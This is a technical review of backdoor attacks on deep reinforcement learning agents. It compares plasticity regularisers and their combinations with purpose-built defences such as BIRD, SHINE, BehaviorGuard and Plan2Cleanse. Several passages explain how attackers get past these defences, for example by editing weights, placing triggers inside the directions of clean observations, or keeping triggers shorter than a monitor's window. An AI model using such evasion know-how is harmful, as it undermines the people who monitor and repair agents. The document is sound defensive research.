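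The learning algorithm might be the reason. A DDPG actor learns only by following the critic's estimates of which actions are better, so anything that stops the critic from learning the false reward also protects the actor. Normalising only the critic, and then only the actor, would test this explanation.

After training, layer normalisation made almost no difference to ASR with DDPG. With MADDPG the attack had already failed, and layer normalisation only made the agents worse at their real task. BTP fell from 1.000 to 0.773 in Predator-Prey and from 0.974 to 0.856 in WorldComm.

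The main experiment showed drawbacks too. Ma and colleagues report that in from-scratch poisoning, layer normalisation reduced BTP by over 30% on Acrobot and MountainCar, two tasks with sparse rewards. This can't be an average over all four attacks, because if both tasks had lost 30%, the equally weighted average for the four simplest tasks could not exceed 0.85, and it was 0.897. The loss probably occurred mainly with BadRL, where that average fell from 0.956 to 0.790. Without an attack, layer normalisation lowered BTP by only 0.004 across the nine tasks, so testing on clean data would not reveal this weakness.

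When layer normalisation was added after training, three of the four attacks produced the same BTP on the simplest tasks, 0.917 ± 0.144. Scores of 1.000 on three tasks and 0.667 on the fourth would give exactly these figures, and one seed in three failing completely would explain the 0.667. Layer normalisation may therefore cause occasional complete failures rather than a small loss in every run. As with spectral normalisation, the cause may be adding it abruptly to a finished network.

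Trainers have a reason to keep layer normalisation if they already use it, and to test it if they use DDPG or MADDPG. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) compared several interventions and found that designs that smooth the loss landscape, such as layer normalisation, preserved plasticity best.

### Do the effects add up?

Developers combine plasticity interventions because this often improves learning. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that networks lose plasticity in several independent ways, so methods that address different causes give additive benefits. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay worked well in all the classification problems they studied.

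*PLASTIC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) combined SAM and layer normalisation with two methods that keep units active. The combination raised a typical human-normalised score from 0.258 to 0.421 on 26 Atari games with limited training. The best single method reached 0.343.

Research on security gives less reason for optimism about combining defences. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys cases in which a defence against one risk makes a model more vulnerable to another. *Amulet* (2025) warns that combined defences can conflict, making the defences less effective or the model less useful.

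Ma and colleagues tested five combinations. The table gives ASR and then BTP in post-training injection.

| Combination | Methods | Simplest control | Physics simulation | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| Swiss Cheese | Layer normalisation, weight decay | 0.739 / 0.916 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
| Lac | Weight clipping, layer normalisation | 0.716 / 0.989 | 0.149 / 1.000 | 0.165 / 0.680 |
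| Plastic | Layer normalisation, SAM, ReDo | 0.715 / 0.942 | 0.229 / 1.000 | 0.368 / 0.724 |
| SLac | Weight clipping, layer normalisation, SAM | 0.740 / 0.932 | 0.207 / 1.000 | 0.417 / 0.816 |
| SSW | Spectral normalisation, SAM, weight clipping | 0.694 / 0.994 | 0.237 / 0.953 | 0.418 / 0.915 |

They conclude from Swiss Cheese and Lac that protective effects do not add up. Swiss Cheese is poor evidence for this because weight decay again seems to have had no effect to add on the physics and robot tasks, where the results match those of layer normalisation alone to three decimal places for all four attacks. Lyle and colleagues had also found that this kind of penalty interferes with deep reinforcement learning, and left it out when they applied layer normalisation to Atari agents.

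Lac is a better test. Averaged equally over the nine tasks, ASR after training was 0.438 with no intervention, 0.405 with layer normalisation, 0.362 with weight clipping and 0.406 with both. The combination therefore protected no better than layer normalisation alone and less well than clipping alone, but it did much less harm to normal performance. Average BTP was 0.888 with both, against 0.817 with layer normalisation and 0.762 with clipping.

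Layer normalisation may explain both results. Ba and colleagues showed that shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor does not change the normalised signals. Clipping doesn't shrink all weights equally, but layer normalisation should still undo much of the loss in signal size, and therefore much of the harm to both the real task and the backdoor.

Lac did not help in from-scratch poisoning either. Its average ASR was 0.615, compared with 0.587 for layer normalisation and 0.612 for clipping. Lac's average is unreliable because its results for TrojDRL and BadRL on the robots are identical to weight decay's, probably because of a copying error.

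### Combinations that include SAM

On the robots, all three combinations with SAM at least doubled ASR after training, from 0.178 to between 0.368 and 0.418. SAM alone raised it to 0.326. Adding SAM to Lac, which gives SLac, raised ASR from 0.165 to 0.417. So SAM accounts for most of the rise, and the other methods did not counteract it.

The largest increases occurred where attacks had been failing. On Half Cheetah, TrojDRL's ASR was 0.000 with no intervention and 0.906 with SSW, while BTP rose from 0.340 to 1.000. The agent trained with SSW would pass an ordinary performance test and take the target action at about nine in ten triggers, whereas the agent with no intervention was visibly broken and its backdoor didn't work.

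On the other tasks (the four simplest and the two physics tasks), the combinations slightly lowered average ASR, from 0.569 with no intervention to 0.553 with Plastic, 0.562 with SLac and 0.542 with SSW. On the physics tasks, SAM alone raised ASR from a baseline of 0.234 to 0.295, while all three combinations brought it close to or below the baseline. Ma and colleagues write that combining these interventions with SAM "may further amplify" backdoor threats, which is accurate for three simulated robots but not for the study as a whole.

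The rise also depends on when the poisoning happens. In from-scratch poisoning, ASR on the robots was 0.595 with no intervention and between 0.580 and 0.606 with the three combinations, so using them from the beginning neither protects the agent nor adds much risk. The risk is greater when a developer updates a finished agent with new experience that an outsider can corrupt. Even if the developer is honest, this training resembles post-training injection, and combining methods to help the agent learn the new material could also help it learn the backdoor.

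A combination of methods can behave differently from its parts, so developers who use one should test that exact combination against known attacks, on their own task, before relying on it. This practical lesson is narrower than the claim by Ma and colleagues that their results on combinations are "a wake-up call for the AI industry".

### Pathological distance

Ma and colleagues propose a number, which they call pathological distance, to predict which combinations will strengthen backdoors. They start from each method's average rank among the eight training settings on weight magnitude, effective rank and sharpness. The distance between two methods is

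√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²),

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences between their average ranks. A combination's pathological distance is the sum over all pairs of its methods.

Weight decay's average ranks are 6.02, 3.15 and 5.09, and layer normalisation's are 5.68, 3.23 and 4.70. The differences are 0.34, −0.08 and 0.39, so Swiss Cheese has a distance of 0.52. The three combinations with SAM have larger distances, and among them ASR on the robots increases with distance.

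| Combination | Pathological distance | ASR on robots | ASR averaged over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 9.43 | 0.368 | 0.491 |
| SLac | 17.42 | 0.417 | 0.514 |
| SSW | 18.64 | 0.418 | 0.500 |

They infer that methods with very different effects interfere less with one another, and so strengthen the backdoor more. But they devised the measure to explain these three results, and two of the three ASRs differ by only 0.001, with spreads of 0.146 and 0.092. The evidence is essentially that Plastic had a lower ASR than the other two. Many other differences would explain that equally well. For example, SLac and SSW both include weight clipping, and Plastic does not. The order also changes when ASR is averaged over all nine tasks, with SLac highest.

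Lac is a counterexample to the simplest version of the idea. The paper doesn't give Lac's distance, but it must be at least 4.40, because weight clipping's average rank on weight magnitude is 1.28 and layer normalisation's is 5.68. That is more than eight times Swiss Cheese's distance and larger than Plastic's average of 3.14 per pair, yet Lac left ASR on the robots slightly below the baseline. Distance might matter only when SAM is present, but three combinations are too few to establish that.

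The measure is a sum over pairs of methods, so adding a method can never lower it, and three methods have three pairs while two have only one. Comparisons between combinations of different sizes therefore mean little. Averaging over pairs would fix this, but the measure would still use ranks, so a slight difference in sharpness would count as much as an enormous one if both moved a method by the same number of places.

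*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) also breaks larger combinations into pairs, but it addresses more directly whether one defence undoes the protection of another. Answering that for SLac would require testing SAM with only clipping and SAM with only layer normalisation, and Ma and colleagues tested neither pair. Pathological distance doesn't avoid the need for such tests, because the ranks it uses come from backdoored agents. A developer would have to run attacks against a new method before calculating its distance from any other.

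## Defences designed for backdoors

Unlike the regularisers, defences designed for backdoors look for the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Most of them work on a finished agent, so someone who downloads an agent can use them without the trainer's help. In published tests they often restore most of the performance lost to the trigger, but they need things that regularisers don't, such as a clean copy of the task, a simulator or recordings of past failures. The tests mostly report the agent's score or win rate while the trigger is present, not ASR.

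### Finding the trigger and retraining the agent

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, exploit a side effect of false rewards. An attacker who rewards the target action also teaches the critic to expect a high total reward when the trigger appears. BIRD has three stages:

1. Search for a small, compact change to the observation that leads the agent to actions its critic rates as highly as possible. In a backdoored agent, this change should resemble the trigger.
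2. Add the change to every observation in a clean copy of the task. If the agent's real score drops by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, treat the agent as backdoored.
3. Reset the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. Then retrain the agent with honest rewards while the recovered trigger keeps appearing, and keep its behaviour in clean states close to what it was.

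The defender needs the agent's weights, its critic and the clean task. The table gives average scores for five backdoored agents per game when every observation contains the real trigger.

| Atari game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, after further clean training | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
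| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 |

In a cooperative StarCraft task, retrained agents won 90.7% of games containing the trigger when neurons were reset, compared with 6.7% without the reset. ReDo also resets neurons, but it picks the least active ones, and training then continues on poisoned data. These differences probably explain much of why it was less effective.

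BIRD's detection stage is less dependable than its repairs. Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean agents per task and reported F1 scores, which combine missed backdoors and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. Most scores were close to 1, but the score for one competitive game was 0.667, the same as a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, remove the need for a clean copy of the task. SHINE analyses runs in which the agent failed, on the assumption that an attacker caused some of them:

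1. Fit a model that predicts each run's final score from its individual steps, and use it to pick out the steps that mattered most in failed runs.
2. At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. What remains visible is probably the trigger.
3. Retrain the agent where triggers still appear, using honest rewards, and keep its behaviour close to the original in states that seem clean.

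SHINE can identify a trigger from only 20 failed runs, but those failures have to happen first. The table compares SHINE with continuing to train the agent in the environment where triggers appear.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Triggers, no defence | Triggers, after continued training | Triggers, after SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders (score) | 685 | 108 | 639 | 833 |
| StarCraft with QMIX (win rate) | 99.6% | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% |
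| You-Shall-Not-Pass (win rate) | 49.8% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% |

In Space Invaders and StarCraft, continued training achieved about three quarters of SHINE's improvement without identifying the trigger. It achieved almost no improvement in the BIRD experiments, where the agent trained without triggers. An agent seems to unlearn a backdoor when it encounters the trigger and receives uncorrupted rewards. Min and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning image classifiers on triggered images with correct labels gave the most durable repair.

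For competitive games, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) searches for opponent behaviour that makes an agent's accumulated reward drop, then retrains the agent to unlearn its response to that behaviour.

BIRD and SHINE both failed against InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack by Vyas and colleagues. On Breakout, agents repaired with SHINE scored 330 after TrojDRL but 5 after InfrectroRL, and agents repaired with BIRD scored 275 and 17. BIRD probably failed because InfrectroRL uses no false rewards, so the critic never learned to assign the trigger a high value.

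### Filtering observations and monitoring activations

Other defences act while the agent runs and leave its weights unchanged. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early one in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The defender collects clean observations, finds the directions in which they vary most, and removes everything outside those directions from each new observation before the agent receives it.

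Suppose two sensors always give equal readings in normal play, and both currently read 2. A trigger that adds 4 to one reading and subtracts 4 from the other gives (6, −2). Projecting this onto the line of equal readings restores (2, 2). A trigger that adds 4 to both gives (6, 6), which already lies on the line, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) demonstrated this weakness in Breakout. The filter removed a trigger in the form of a white square in the corner of the screen, but not one that looked like a missing brick. The missing brick resembles ordinary play, although the game's rules never produce that particular gap. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

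The filter would probably do little against the triggers in the main study. A CartPole state has only four numbers, and all of them vary in normal play, so the filter has no unused direction to remove. A range check would catch the false cart speed of 100, but not a MountainCar speed of 0.07, which normal driving can produce.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a newer version of the filter to agents that manage radio networks, and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations. Its threat model assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the directions used by clean observations. Projecting onto those directions removes any such trigger by construction, so full recovery is weak evidence about other triggers. The threat model also assumes that the policy has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation could help here, because an imperfect filter leaves part of the trigger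 behind and a smoother network would respond less to it. Nobody appears to have tested the filter and spectral normalisation together.

After showing that the filter could fail, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis monitored the network's activations instead. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent must avoid lava and the trigger is a cross of lava squares. They recorded each neuron's normal range, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its activations, over 10,000 clean episodes. Their detector flags an episode when too many neurons leave their ranges. It caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

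These figures are for the best of nine sets of ranges, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. A defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't choose the best setting this way. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 3% of alarms would be real. The detector doesn't repair the agent, so an alarm is useful only if a human or a backup system can take over.

### BehaviorGuard

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, ignore the trigger and monitor the agent's choices. Their defence needs the probability the agent gives to each action, but not its rewards or any retraining. It works as follows:

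1. In clean runs, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability.
2. At each later step, compute a drift score from the current probabilities p:

   drift = ½ × Σ ((p − μ) ÷ σ)²

3. Mark the step as suspicious if its drift exceeds the 95th percentile of the clean runs.
4. After five suspicious steps in a row, replace the agent's action half the time with a reference action, the one most common at that point in the clean runs.

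Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a trigger pushes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, each is 2.4 standard deviations from its mean and the drift is 5.76. If each were one standard deviation from its mean, the drift would be 1.

By design, 5% of clean steps look suspicious. If steps were independent, five suspicious steps in a row would occur by chance about once in three million steps. Neighbouring steps in a game resemble each other, so false alarms will be more common, but normal scores barely changed in the tests.

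Against triggers, the defence raised scores from 33 to 518 in Breakout and from 141 to 1,656 in Seaquest. Yu and colleagues also tested newer attacks, including one that keeps the false rewards within normal bounds. The table shows the share of lost performance that each defence recovered, where 1 means a return to the clean level.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
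| Bounded false rewards | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger spread over several steps, one agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Trigger spread over several steps, cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

This correction is crude but works surprisingly well. The reference action depends only on the step number, not on what is happening in the game, and half of the suspicious actions still go through. Yet the defended Breakout agent outscored the same agent without a trigger, 518 to 445. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above 1 to "regularization effects". Atari games can be quite repetitive, so a fixed list of actions may suit them. A test with random starting positions would show whether the method depends on this repetition.

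If the clean runs come from the suspect agent, the defender needs to know that no trigger appeared in them. If they come from a separate, trusted agent, the defender could deploy that agent instead.

The guard cannot respond to a trigger that lasts fewer than five steps, so it cannot stop a single well-timed bad action. Yu and colleagues have not tested attackers who deliberately keep drift low. They also list continuous actions as future work, even though their competitive games already use them. The simulated robots in the main study also have continuous actions.

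### Plan2Cleanse

*Plan2Cleanse* treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. The defender needs a simulator and query access to the agent, but not the agent's weights or any clean data.

In competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of opponent moves, the defence controls the opponent's moves in simulation. It searches for moves that make the agent fail using Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that game-playing programs use to look for good moves. The search tries many sequences, scores each by how much reward the agent loses, and concentrates later attempts around the most damaging moves. The defence then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause failure.

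The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the radio-network tasks, the agent assigns phones to base stations and a malicious phone supplies the trigger.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, backdoor responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
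| Radio network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. PolicyCleanse did no better than random search on the ant race, so triggers in that task are probably easy to find by accident.

For Atari games, the defence divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time. If only one of the squares changes the agent's action when covered, that square gets a vote. The square with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger.

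Once in use, the agent acts normally until the opponent's move resembles a known trigger. The defence then simulates small variations on the agent's planned action and chooses the one that leads to the most reward over the next few steps. Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the humanoid race, and about 26 milliseconds in the radio network, where planning is simpler.

With triggers present, Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a clean agent. Some of that gain must come from planning itself, which could help any agent, so the evaluation should have included a clean agent with the same planner. On the ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. In Pong, where scores range from −1 to 1, Plan2Cleanse raised the triggered score from 0.03 to 0.95, but only to 0.75 in a separate test with a larger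 trigger.

The planner can correct a backdoor only if the search has found its trigger, and no tree search can cover every possibility. *Plan2Cleanse* recommends repeating the search with different random seeds. Newer run-time defences include *PolicyGuard* (2026), which aims to catch attacks at individual steps.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

Three of these papers tested the subspace filter on Breakout, with very different results.

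| Paper | No trigger, no filter | No trigger, with filter | Trigger, no filter | Trigger, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BIRD* | 298 | 142 | 8 | 140 |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 22.9 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 21.5 |

The filter halves normal performance in two papers and barely affects it in the third. *Plan2Cleanse* ended each Breakout game after 550 steps and showed the trigger in 20% of steps, whereas the BIRD experiments showed it in every step. Without a defence, triggered agents kept 71% of their normal score in *Plan2Cleanse* and 3% in the BIRD experiments, so a defence had much less performance to recover in *Plan2Cleanse*.

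The baseline results are also uncertain. For both BIRD and the subspace filter, *Plan2Cleanse* reports identical means and spreads with and without triggers. Either the triggers had no effect on the defended agents or someone copied the figures. *Plan2Cleanse* also reports a failure to reproduce SHINE's published results, despite using the official code and corresponding with SHINE's first author. Yu and colleagues, however, found SHINE among the best defences they tested.

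### Comparison with the regularisers

The defences differ most clearly in what the defender must have.

| Defence | When it acts | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping, spectral normalisation, SAM | During training | Control of the training run |
| BIRD | Before deployment | Weights, critic and a clean copy of the task |
| SHINE | After an attack | Weights and recordings of failed runs |
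| Subspace filter | At every step | Clean observations |
| Activation monitoring | While the agent runs | Access to activations and clean runs |
| BehaviorGuard | While the agent runs | Action probabilities and clean runs |
| Plan2Cleanse | Before deployment and during use | A simulator |

Regularisers usually need less computation than defences designed for backdoors. Clipping adds almost none, and even SAM only doubles the computation for each update. Yu and colleagues timed 1,000 Atari episodes, including each defence's preparation. These took 14 minutes with no defence, 35 minutes with BehaviorGuard, 1.3 hours with BIRD, 2.2 hours with the subspace filter and 6.8 hours with SHINE. BIRD and SHINE add no delay once the repair is finished, but the subspace filter made the agent more than five times slower for as long as it was in use.

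The purpose-built defences appear to have much larger effects. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BIRD recovered 88% of the performance lost to standard attacks, whereas weight clipping lowered average ASR by only about 17%, even in post-training injection. These percentages measure different things, and a lower ASR might restore almost no performance in tasks where the remaining bad actions still lose the game. But this difference in measures alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since clipping sometimes raised ASR.

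No published study appears to test a plasticity intervention and a purpose-built defence on the same backdoored agents. The closest is an experiment in *BIRD* in which the attacker knows how the defence works and penalises large weights while planting the backdoor, so that no neuron responds strongly enough to stand out. This penalty closely resembles weight decay, so the experiment gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of defence. The table shows Space Invaders scores.

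| Backdoored agents | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weight penalty | 610 | 19 | 543 |
| With the weight penalty | 582 | 170 | 512 |

The penalty seems to have weakened the backdoor somewhat, although the agents still lost 71% of their score when the trigger appeared. BIRD recovered most of the loss with or without the penalty, an effect much too large to be due to chance. The penalty's effect is uncertain because each row averages only five agents and the score of 19 has a standard deviation of 87.

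Attackers who know about the defence remain a problem for both kinds of method. They can switch off clipping or SAM when they inject a backdoor after training, hide a trigger from the subspace filter, or edit weights to get past BIRD and SHINE. Yuan and colleagues tried to evade SHINE with a trigger that moves around the screen, but agents hardly learned that backdoor, so the attempt did not really test the defence.

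A direct comparison on the agents from the main study would be fairly easy. BIRD would need changes because it searches for compact patches in images, and the triggers in that study are single false readings. But the search should be simpler, since a CartPole agent has only four readings to check. Running BIRD or a simulator search on agents trained with and without each regulariser would also show whether clipping or SAM makes a backdoor harder to find.
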